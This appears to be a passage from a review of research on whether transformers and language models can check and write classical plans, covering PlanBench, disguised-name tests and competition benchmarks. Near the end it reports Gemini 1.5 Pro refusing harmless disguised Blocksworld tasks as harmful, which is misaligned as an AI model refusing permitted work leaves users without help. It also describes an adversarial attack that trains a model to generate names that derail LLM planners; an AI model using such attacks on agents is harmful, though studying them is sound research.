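| Well-formed | Every listed effect really changes the fact, whenever the action is allowed | Count additions and deletions | Success |
| General STRIPS | May add a fact that is already true or delete one that is already false | Find the last action that affected it | Failure in some domains |
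| Conditional effects | Effects may depend on the current state | Work out what each action did | Failure in some domains |

Blocksworld is well-formed, so an action such as unstack(C, A) changes every fact listed in its effects whenever it is allowed. Each fact therefore alternates between true and false, and a checker can track it by counting. The checker starts at 1 if the fact is initially true and 0 if not, adds 1 for each action that makes it true, and subtracts 1 for each action that makes it false.

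In the six-action plan for three blocks, the arm is empty at the start. Before the fifth action, pick-up(A), two actions (unstack and pick-up) have made that fact false and two (put-down and stack) have made it true. The count is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the arm is empty and the action is allowed. The order of the four earlier actions doesn't affect the count. If a plan contains a forbidden action, the counts are correct up to that point, which is enough to reject the plan.

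Counting fails when actions can repeat an effect. One of the test domains has coloured balls and bags, and in its general version a plan may add red to a bag that already contains red. If a plan adds red twice and then removes it once, the count is 2 − 1 = 1, although the bag no longer contains red. The checker has to track whether red was last added or removed. Sarrof and colleagues based a proof on this problem, using a domain with one fact and three actions, which make the fact true, make it false or do nothing. The valid plans for making the fact true are exactly the FlipFlop inputs that leave the switch on.

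The example for conditional effects is the puzzle Lights Out, where pressing a light flips it and its neighbours between on and off. A light's final state depends on whether an odd or even number of presses affected it. A checker for such plans could therefore also solve PARITY.

These arguments first assume a *fixed universe*, in which every task has the same objects. The program can then keep a separate count for every fact, such as the 16 facts of the three-block task. This is impossible if longer plans also introduce new objects, because the program can't include a line for every future object in advance. Sarrof and colleagues therefore extended the language to C*-RASP, which can test whether two object names are the same regardless of which object they refer to. To check whether block 212 is clear, the program counts the earlier actions that name the same block in the relevant place.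 With this addition, the predictions in the table also hold for a growing set of objects. In practice, training has to prepare the network for unfamiliar names, for example by randomly shifting the object numbers.

### The experiments

Sarrof and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Half the plans were valid, so guessing would score 50%.

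In Lights Out with conditional effects, the networks never did better than guessing, even at the lengths they had trained on. Sarrof and colleagues then rewrote the puzzle in a well-formed way, with a separate action for each on/off combination of the lights that a press affects. Pressing a corner light affects that light and its two neighbours, so it needs eight versions. The 25 lights need 512 actions in all. On this version the networks were almost perfect at every length. Each action now states which of the affected lights were on, so whoever writes the plan has already kept track of the lights for the network that checks it.

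The bags gave a less extreme result. Networks learned both versions almost perfectly at the training lengths, though one run on the general version failed to learn and Sarrof and colleagues left it out. The versions came apart on larger tasks:

| Test with bags and colours | Well-formed | General STRIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions, 13 objects | 100.0% | 80.2% |
| 100 actions, 14 objects | 100.0% | 71.7% |
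| 100 actions, 15 objects | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| 141–160 actions, 15 objects | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| 161–180 actions, 15 objects | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| 181–200 actions, 15 objects | 99.3% | 63.5% |

The longest training plans involved only about ten objects, so all six rows have more objects than the model saw in training. In the general version, most of the drop had occurred by 100 actions, and longer plans added only another three percentage points. These figures support the distinction between the two versions more clearly than they support an explanation based on length alone.

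In the third domain, a robot carries light and heavy balls between rooms. The theory predicts success for both versions. With 140 objects and 180 to 199 actions, accuracy was 98.1% for the well-formed version and 90.1% for the delete-free one. The guarantee applies only once training inputs are long enough, and inputs of 100 actions may have been too short.

Sarrof and colleagues checked the ten domains of the 2023 learning track by hand and found that 70% are well-formed. Satellite is an exception, because a satellite may take the same picture twice. But a domain that isn't well-formed isn't necessarily hard to check. No action in Satellite deletes a picture, so checking whether a picture has been taken only requires seeing whether any action has added it.

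Although Blocksworld is also well-formed, the standard transformers that Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained failed on it. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns an idealised learner and networks that learn their position codes or have none. Núñez-Molina and colleagues used two other schemes, including rotary encoding, which is common in current language models. Their result does show that ordinary training can fail even in a favourable domain.

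### Pretrained models and written notes

Language models have seen far more text than these small networks, which might have taught them to pick out the last relevant event. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Born a Transformer* on Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. One task was to find the last occurrence of a symbol and name its neighbour, which is FlipFlop in another form. The models did poorly, but they also did poorly on finding the first occurrence, which is learnable according to the theory. After the models were trained further on these tasks, their results matched the theory better, and Veitsman and colleagues concluded that pretraining does not remove the limits on length generalisation. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and all of them are now well behind the best models.

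Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, with a fixed vocabulary, a chain of thought that has a C-RASP program cannot take a transformer beyond TC⁰. The extra power that Merrill and Sabharwal found in written steps is therefore not guaranteed to carry over to longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues restored the guarantee with two changes to the chain of thought. Each place in the input gets a unique marker, so that the network can find it again, and the steps record changes of value ("0 to 1") instead of values. With an unlimited supply of markers, a transformer can then learn to imitate any Turing machine.

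Small networks were trained on inputs of up to length 30. On a version of the problem with five balls, markers kept the networks accurate up to about 1.7 times that length, and adding the record of changes improved them further. On PARITY, the networks handled inputs twice as long with the record of changes alone, but failed with ordinary notes.

The same notation would also fix the count in the bag example. If a model writes "no change" when a plan adds red for the second time, only one addition counts, and the later removal brings the total to 0. Plans in general STRIPS then become as easy to check as plans in a well-formed domain, as long as the notes are correct.

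### From checking plans to finding them

A network that writes a plan also has to choose each step, and next-token training can teach it to choose badly. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this with a map in which several separate paths lead away from a central point. The network receives the list of connections and a goal at the end of one path, and must write the route from the centre to the goal. Only the first step requires a choice, since every later point has just one way onwards.

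During training, the network's input always includes the correct route so far, so it quickly learns to follow the only available connection. This shortcut predicts nearly every token correctly without using the goal, but it doesn't predict the first step. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that learning the first step at this stage is at least as hard as learning PARITY. The trained network picks a path at random and then follows it without error. A model trained only to continue correct plans could fail in the same way, choosing a poor first action and then a series of sensible-looking ones.

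Researchers have since found several remedies. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the training objective causes the failure, and a transformer learns the task if it has to predict several tokens ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a network trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token achieved nearly 100% success on all the maps tested. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a network compute several steps ahead internally before it outputs a token, which improved its results on mazes and Sudoku. More simply, a model that writes notes can trace the path backwards from the goal, which never requires a choice between branches, and then copy it in reverse.

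*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that small transformers learned to search a graph when they had the right training examples, but that learning became harder as the graphs grew. Using larger models or having them write out their steps did not solve the problem. The paper left open whether much larger models would do better, and frontier models have since solved planning tasks with hundreds of objects.

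The results of Sarrof and colleagues do not settle what such models can do, because they concern checking a plan without notes, which is a different problem from finding one. Their proofs of failure also rely on plans that add and remove the same fact many times, which a good plan rarely needs to do. Their guarantee of success does not specify how much training is enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) recounts a proof that no algorithm can compute, for C-RASP tasks in general, how long the training inputs must be. Lin, Bergsträßer and colleagues mention in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that this length can be computed for C-RASP programs with one layer and, under some restrictions, with two.

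A model that can run code can write a short program to validate a long plan, so it does not need to check the plan inside its own network. If the model writes the validator correctly, it is as reliable on the six-thousandth action as on the first.

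## Tests in which models write whole plans

The most direct way to test planning is to give a language model a domain and a task, ask for a complete plan, and run a validator on the answer. A plan with one forbidden action among five hundred fails, just as an empty answer does. The model has to read the rules, choose the actions, keep track of the facts and write the plan in the right format, so a low score alone doesn't show which of these went wrong.

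### PlanBench and the early models

A group at Arizona State University built the first widely used test of this kind. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) describe eight types of question, with about 26,250 prompts in all. Two types require the model to write a plan, either any valid one or an optimal one. The other six test related skills, such as predicting what a plan will do.

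Most published scores come from 600 Blocksworld tasks, which have three to five blocks and need between 2 and 16 actions. A program generates each task in PDDL and turns it into English with fixed templates. The prompt explains the rules, usually shows one solved example, and then gives the new task. The model answers with commands in English, and another program translates these into PDDL so VAL can check them.

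In one of these tasks, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to put orange on red. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, moved yellow to the table, moved red to the table, and then stacked orange on red. VAL accepted the plan, although it used six actions and four would have been enough, because red could have stayed on blue. The two-stage policy, which first puts every block on the table, would produce the same plan.

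The first version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), released in February, covered two versions of GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM. Only about 3% of the models' plans were valid. The second version, released in May, added newer models. With one solved example in the prompt, the original GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206.

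Two changes to the prompt made little difference. GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 tasks without an example, and 214 when the prompt told it to write out the state before and after each action. It did worse when the tasks were written in PDDL, solving 75 with an example and 106 without. After Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1,000 other Blocksworld tasks and their plans, it solved 122.

For comparison, 50 people each received one random task. Of the 50, 39 wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

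Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked GPT-4's plans under easier rules to see how badly the plans failed. They ignored all preconditions, so every action was allowed, and ignored any effect that makes a fact false. About 39% of the plans still didn't reach the goal. These plans lacked at least one action needed to reach the goal, so correcting one misplaced action would not have fixed them.

The second version concludes that "LLMs can't plan even in a simple common sense domain" when they work without help. This was a fair conclusion about the models of early 2023, since the tasks were tiny, most people could do them, and neither examples nor extra training helped the models much. But the claim is about language models in general, and the evidence came from a few models, none trained to reason at length before answering.

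### Reasoning models in 2024 and 2025

Scores on the 600 tasks rose slowly until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early large reasoning model (LRM). Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, had tested it alongside recent conventional models. The table gives each model's better score from two kinds of English prompt, one with a solved example and one without.

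| Model or planner | Tasks solved (of 600) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 63% |
| o1-preview | 587 | 97.8% |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 100% |

Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per task on a personal computer, and o1-preview took 40 seconds. OpenAI charged about $42 per 100 tasks for o1-preview, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

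The test had become too easy to show where o1-preview would fail, so Valmeekam and colleagues wrote 110 larger Blocksworld tasks, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. The model solved only 26 of them (24%), mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions. On hard tasks its reasoning stopped getting longer, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had limited its length. If so, the limit may explain part of the decline.

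A longer study by the same group, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), added two domains. The model solved 94% of 200 tasks in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, but only 7 of 55 small Sokoban levels. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, while finding a plan in the other two domains takes polynomial time. This difference in complexity can't explain the failures by itself, because the boards had at most 10 by 10 squares and four boxes.

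They also made 100 Blocksworld tasks impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model recognised 27 of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. A complete planner can search every reachable state in tasks this small and so determine whether a plan exists.

By mid-2025 the best models handled small Blocksworld tasks easily, but some other domains defeated them. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine models 93 tasks from old planning competitions, all in PDDL. For comparison, they ran Fast Downward with LAMA's settings for up to ten minutes per task. The two best models each solved 59 tasks, or 63.4%:

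| Domain | Tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | o1 | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Elevator | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Satellite | 20 | 17 | 14 | 20 |
| Barman | 14 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Tidybot | 19 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| **All** | **93** | **59** | **59** | **91** |

In Barman, a robot mixes drinks and must empty and clean each glass before refilling it. In Tidybot, robots with limited reach tidy a house where objects block each other. In both domains, many actions are needed only to make later ones possible. On some tasks, o1 wrongly concluded that no plan existed, and two Gemini models sometimes ran out of output tokens before finishing.

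These tasks date from 2000 to 2014, so the models may have seen solutions to them. Goebel and Zips say they cannot tell recall from reasoning in the easy domains. But the Barman and Tidybot tasks were public too, and that didn't help the models much.

Most invalid plans from older models include an action that is not allowed when the plan calls for it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of prompting four models from 2024 and early 2025, chosen because none was a reasoning model. At best, GPT-4o solved 31 of 40 tasks in five domains when it wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 23 when it answered directly. Of the plans that failed, 89% included an action whose preconditions did not hold. Most of the others followed the rules but did not reach the goal.

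### Current models and competition planners

In the most demanding test so far, Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, with the same range of sizes as the competition's tasks. Because the tasks are new, they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data, though descriptions of the domains certainly were.

Each prompt contained the PDDL domain and task, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. The model got one attempt and no tools, so it could not run code or call a planner. VAL checked whether the plan was valid. Each planner ran for up to 30 minutes per task with 8 GiB of memory. LAMA stopped at its first plan, since any valid plan counted.

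OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5, released four months after GPT-4.1, solved 205, one more than LAMA. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, ahead of the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, a newer planner that won the satisficing track in 2023.

Written reasoning probably accounts for much of the jump from 20 to 205. The prompt was to provide only the plan, so GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had to begin with the first action. GPT-5 could reason at length before writing its answer.

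The results by domain look very different from the totals. The table shows them for LAMA and three models from 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek R1:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Largest task | LAMA | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 477 blocks | 28 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Childsnack | 284 children | 18 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| Floortile | 899 tiles | 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
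| Miconic | 470 passengers | 45 | 27 | 23 | 35 |
| Rovers | 29 rovers | 34 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Sokoban | 78 boxes | 21 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Spanner | 474 spanners | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 |
| Transport | 49 vehicles | 33 | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| **All** | | **204** | **157** | **155** | **205** |

GPT-5 and LAMA solved nearly the same number of tasks overall, 205 and 204, only because of two domains. In Childsnack and Spanner, GPT-5 solved 83 tasks and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, GPT-5 solved 122 and LAMA solved 171. A different choice of domains could have put either one well ahead.

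Spanner shows why a planner can struggle with a task that a person finds obvious. The man has to collect enough single-use spanners on his way to the gate to tighten every nut, and a reader who understands what "single-use" implies picks up every spanner on the path. LAMA's estimates come partly from the relaxed task, in which spanners don't wear out, so one spanner seems to be enough for all the nuts. The estimates therefore don't favor collecting more, and the search can waste time exploring the many ways of arriving with too few.

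### Failures and complexity

If computational complexity caused the failures, models should do well in domains where finding a plan takes polynomial time and badly in Sokoban. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro do not follow this pattern:

| Domain | Finding any plan | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Polynomial | 45 | 15 (LAMA) |
| Miconic | Polynomial | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers | Polynomial | 16 | 34 |
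| Sokoban | PSPACE-complete | 15 | 22 |

The planner figure for Spanner covers only LAMA. Gemini did better relative to the best planner in Sokoban, the one domain known to be hard, than in Rovers, where finding a plan is easy in theory.

Miconic is even easier, because the lift can take passengers to their floors one at a time. But each passenger has to board and leave, so a plan for 470 passengers needs at least 940 actions, plus the lift's moves. If a model got each action right 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete 1,000 actions without a mistake only 37% of the time.

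GPT-5 came much closer to LAMA in Blocksworld than in Rovers, even though LAMA's longest plans in both domains have 1,194 actions, so plan length can't be the whole explanation. The model probably has to look up more facts in Rovers. Each rover has its own routes and equipment and can send data only from certain places, so the model has to find many separate facts in a long description.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 more tasks than GPT-5, and almost all of that gain came from Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile and Transport.

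Models can now write very long plans. The longest valid one in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues has 1,729 actions. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models did steadily worse on simplified Sokoban puzzles that needed more than 25 moves, and suggested a fundamental constraint on planning ahead. The decline may be real for those puzzles, but a general limit of 25 moves is hard to accept when models can write hundreds of correct actions on other tasks.

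### Known strategies and computing cost

LAMA and Scorpion Maidu receive only a PDDL file, so they would treat Blocksworld the same way if nobody had ever written about it. A language model has been trained on decades of work on these domains, and Gemini often used the two-stage policy. A model can still follow a memorized method on new tasks, even though it can't recite a memorized plan for them.

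A short program that carries out the two-stage policy would solve all 45 Blocksworld tasks, more than Gemini or any of the planners solved. The totals therefore show that Gemini can recognise a familiar kind of problem from its formal description, choose a method without being told, and usually carry it out correctly, but not that it searches better than LAMA. Applying a known method in this way is valuable in practice, since much human planning works the same way, but it is a different ability from finding a plan in a domain with no known method. Tests with disguised names and new domains are meant to separate the two abilities.

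The lead over Scorpion Maidu is also small. Each model had one attempt per task, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the 11-task difference could be luck.

The planners used far less computing power. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1, whose size is public, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. They paid about $100 to run GPT-5 and $9 to run DeepSeek R1 on the 360 tasks and their disguised versions, or about 14 cents and 1 cent per attempt.

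Those prices are low for a user with one problem to solve. They have also fallen since 2024, when o1-preview cost 42 cents per task on tasks with at most five blocks. GPT-5 always answered within 30 minutes and Gemini 2.5 Pro within ten, similar to the planners' time limit. Cost matters more for a system that plans thousands of times a day, where a planner that needs a fraction of a second has a large advantage.

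### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so their results don't show how models compare with optimal planners. One PlanBench test required optimal plans, and GPT-4 found them for 198 of 600 problems, almost as many as when any valid plan was accepted. But in problems with five blocks or fewer, a valid plan is often also a shortest one.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on much larger Blocksworld tasks. In most of them, each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions. The shortest plan then has a simple form: clear the goal blocks, put everything else on the table, and build the new tower. Its length is

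2 × (number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1).

One of their tasks has 50 blocks, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are stacked above block 3 and three above block 16. Moving a block takes two actions, so clearing those ten and then moving block 3 takes at least 22. The other 38 blocks don't need to move. The hard part is working out from a shuffled list of facts which blocks are in the way.

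Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA began to fail at about 25 and an optimal planner solved none of the tasks. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini follows the theoretical optimum almost perfectly, but in their series with a growing number of goal blocks, only about 58% of its plans were valid and 21% were optimal. When each tower held two goal blocks, the share of valid plans was the same, but only 10% were optimal, and valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

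The planners also had only 60 seconds per task, compared with the 30 minutes Corrêa and colleagues allowed. The main tasks avoid the deadlocks that make finding shortest plans in Blocksworld NP-hard. The results show that Gemini can exploit a simple structure that general planners miss, but not that it can solve the hard version of the problem.

The study also found that in successful attempts, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, whether the plan was short or long. This suggests that it worked through the task step by step. Failed attempts often came close to the largest number of tokens it ever produced, so an output limit may have caused some of the failures. At 47 tokens per action, a budget of 65,536 tokens would run out after about 1,400 actions.

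### Models released since

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 writes whole plans for PDDL tasks. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026) has some of the closest results, but it tests models as phone assistants, which have to use tools, remember information and hand work to other agents. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9%, Claude Fable 5 74.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.2%.

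These scores suggest that the newer models are better at organising work, but they give little evidence of whether GPT-6 could keep track of 29 rovers. The tasks by Corrêa and colleagues could still test this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 of the 360, including 29 of the 45 in the Rovers domain.

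## Tests with disguised names and unfamiliar domains

A model that solves a Blocksworld task may be using the rules in the prompt or what it has read elsewhere about stacking blocks. To tell these apart, researchers use *obfuscation*, which changes the names in the task but not its logic. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains at the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners could handle any domain. A classical planner uses names only as labels, so renaming doesn't affect it. If a language model's score drops, either the old names were helping it or the new ones are hindering it.

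### Mystery Blocksworld

Valmeekam and colleagues disguised their 600 small Blocksworld tasks in two ways and called the result Mystery Blocksworld. One version uses misleading English words. Here is the action of picking a block up from the table, before and after the change:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
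               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))

(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (province ?x) (planet ?x) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?x) (not (province ?x))
               (not (planet ?x)) (not (harmony))))
```

The other version uses random strings, so "pick up" becomes "1jpkithdyjmlikck" and "clear" becomes "aqcjuuehivl8auwt". Random strings avoid the false associations that misleading words bring in, but they are hard to tell apart, and each one takes up several tokens. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a milder disguise with short labels, such as act3 for stacking and pred7 for one block being on another.

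GPT-4 solved one task in plain English but failed the disguised version. The task was to put the orange block on the red one, starting with yellow on orange and red on blue. With misleading words, GPT-4's plan in effect began by taking red off blue, putting red down and picking yellow up from the table. The third action failed because yellow was still on orange. The plan's first four actions had the same names, in the same order, as the solved example in the prompt, which suggests that GPT-4 copied the pattern without checking that it fitted. The disguise was not the only cause, because GPT-4 also failed the same task in PDDL with ordinary names. It again followed the example and tried to pick up orange with yellow on top of it.

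The table shows how many of the 600 tasks each model solved when the prompt was in English, except that o1-preview and o1-mini received the random strings in PDDL:

| Model | Solved example in prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 346 | 19 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 284 | 21 | – |
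| o1-mini | no | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview | no | 587 | 317 | 224 |

GPT-4 solved 54 of the tasks with misleading words when prompted to write out the state before and after each action. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes on the ordinary tasks probably came from pattern matching, because real reasoning should still work when the names change.

Some failures were unrelated to planning. Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the tasks with misleading words, on the grounds that a response would be harmful. Words such as "attack" and "pain" may have triggered refusals learned in safety training.

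The reasoning model o1-preview was the first to do reasonably well, with 52.8% on misleading words and 37.3% on random strings. The gap is hard to interpret because the prompt format also changed, and switching from English to PDDL had already halved GPT-4's score on tasks with ordinary names, from 210 to 106. o1-preview also took longer on the disguised tasks, averaging 83 seconds for misleading words and 111 for random strings, compared with 40 for ordinary names. It wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable tasks with random strings impossible, which it never did with ordinary names.

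The drop seen in Blocksworld also occurred in Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 tasks with ordinary names and 52% with new ones, according to Valmeekam and colleagues.

### Renamed competition tasks

Corrêa and colleagues also ran their 360 competition-sized tasks with random strings in place of every action, fact and object name. GPT-4.1, which had solved 20 tasks, now solved none. The other models lost very different amounts:

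| Domain (45 tasks each) | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did Gemini recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 19 → 3 | 21 → 12 | 34 → 31 | yes |
| Floortile | 5 → 0 | 10 → 3 | 25 → 18 | yes |
| Sokoban | 10 → 0 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 | yes |
| Transport | 16 → 9 | 27 → 21 | 30 → 34 | yes |
| Childsnack | 33 → 28 | 38 → 33 | 44 → 40 | no |
| Miconic | 27 → 14 | 35 → 28 | 36 → 35 | no |
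| Rovers | 9 → 5 | 14 → 10 | 16 → 15 | no |
| Spanner | 38 → 34 | 45 → 38 | 45 → 44 | no |
| **All** | **157 → 93** | **205 → 152** | **245 → 231** | |

GPT-5's tie with the planner LAMA depended on familiar names. With the names disguised, LAMA still solves 204 tasks, but GPT-5 solves only 152. Gemini went from 11 tasks ahead of the planner Scorpion Maidu to three behind, which is close enough to call them equal.

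When strings replaced the original names, DeepSeek R1 kept only 3 of its 34 successes in Blocksworld, Floortile and Sokoban, but 62 of 71 in Childsnack and Spanner. Perhaps the model had used the original names to recall methods for well-known puzzles. Or perhaps the strings did more harm in domains where it has to keep track of a changing arrangement of objects.

Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning, which Google lets users see, that the model often recognized the domain despite the disguise. For instance, it could identify Sokoban from rules about pushing things around a grid, although every name was a random string. It consistently recognized four of the eight domains and never recognized the other four.

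Gemini recognised four of the domains despite the new names, so it could still use whatever it had read about them. The other four are a better test. In those, it solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the ordinary names. It also solved seven fewer in the domains it recognised, down from 104 to 97. If Gemini had depended on recalling methods by the name of the domain, it should have lost far more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise.

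This is good, though incomplete, evidence that Gemini can plan from the rules it is given. A model may use a remembered method without naming the domain. Childsnack, Miconic and Spanner have simple strategies that a careful reader could work out from the rules. In Rovers, where that is harder, Gemini solved few tasks even with ordinary names, so disguising the names could not lower its score much. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, so differences of this size may be luck.

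Gemini also wrote much more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its token limit, so it might have solved some of the 14 lost tasks with a higher limit.

### Names chosen to cause failure

Some names may cause more failures than random strings do. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to generate names that make other models fail. They first trained it on sets of random words that had already caused many failures. They then had it generate new sets and rewarded it whenever a DeepSeek model failed on a task that used them, with a smaller additional reward for names far in meaning from the originals. They also gave it hints, generated by another language model from the failed attempts, about which kinds of name had caused trouble.

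Obadinma and Zhu tested the names on three simple tasks, all in English. In Go To Object, an agent on a grid has to reach a particular object. In Unlock it has to fetch a key and open a door. The third task was Blocksworld. For each kind of disguise they used 250 problems, five for each set of names, and a solver confirmed that every problem could still be solved. The table shows how often the models wrote a valid plan when they answered directly:

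| Task | Model | Ordinary names | Random words | Names from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | DeepSeek R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go To Object | DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go To Object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Obadinma and Zhu report drops of more than 70%, but these come from the worst cases, such as o4-mini on Unlock. In Blocksworld, the specially chosen names lowered o4-mini's performance hardly more than random words did. The drops were also smaller when DeepSeek R1 chose one action at a time and saw the result before choosing the next. Its success rate then fell only from 100% to 92% on Go To Object, but still fell from 99% to 53% on Unlock.

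When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek R1 to translate the strange names back into sensible ones, it recovered most of the meanings, even for sets of names it had failed to plan with. It planned well after they rewrote the Go To Object tasks with its translations. It had enough information to solve the original tasks, but did not translate the names on its own when asked for a plan.

These results concern the worst names a trained attacker could find, so they do not predict how well a model will handle the odd names found in ordinary work. Both models in the table date from 2025, and the tests covered few models and tasks because they were expensive. But the attack is a practical concern for agents, because someone who can change the names in an agent's task could make its planning fail without making the task any harder for a solver.

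### Domains outside the training data

A renamed domain still has its old structure, which a model may recognise. Researchers can rule this out only by using a domain the model hasn't seen, and that is difficult with models trained on much of the internet. With small models they can at least control the planning examples used in further training, or *fine-tuning*.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 40,000 tasks and their plans from ten competition domains. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks from the same domains, but for none of the 500 tasks from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase. These failed plans were correctly written and mostly obeyed the preconditions, but they looped or wandered without approaching the goal.

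Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, had found much the same with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. They trained it on 4,000 tasks from each of eight domains, described in English, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. It solved at least 98.5% of new tasks of this length in every domain, but only about 35% of tasks that needed 17 to 32 actions. It solved none in two unseen domains, Hanoi and Storage.

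Huang and colleagues then tried to find out which part of planning the model lacked. When they shuffled the order of the rules and facts in the training examples, the share of plans in the unseen domains that contained only allowed actions rose from 20% to 76%. When they also trained the model to write out every action's conditions and effects, the share rose to 100%. Even then, no plan reached its goal, so the model had learned to follow a new domain's rules but not to choose actions that achieve a goal.

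*Reinforcement learning*, in which a model is rewarded for good answers it produces, helped a little. Huang and colleagues gave full reward for a valid plan and partial reward for a plan that shared a stretch of actions with a known solution. Their model solved 12.5% of the tasks in the unseen domains. Belcamino and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, basing rewards on VAL's results, but their model still solved none.

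The two studies got very different results on renamed tasks. The model trained by Huang and colleagues solved 98.5% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 0% of the renamed ones. None of its plans for the renamed tasks could be carried out, and it often repeated irrelevant actions from its training domains. Belcamino and colleagues included renamed tasks in the training, with fresh labels such as a_0 and p_3 for each task. Their model solved 71.4% of renamed test tasks in the ten domains, including all those in Blocksworld, but its success rate in the Maintenance domain fell from 98% to 0%.

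Training can therefore teach even a very small model to handle arbitrary names in most domains it was trained on. But this model also solved no problems in the two unseen domains. Handling new names is a separate ability from planning in a new domain, and only weak evidence of it.

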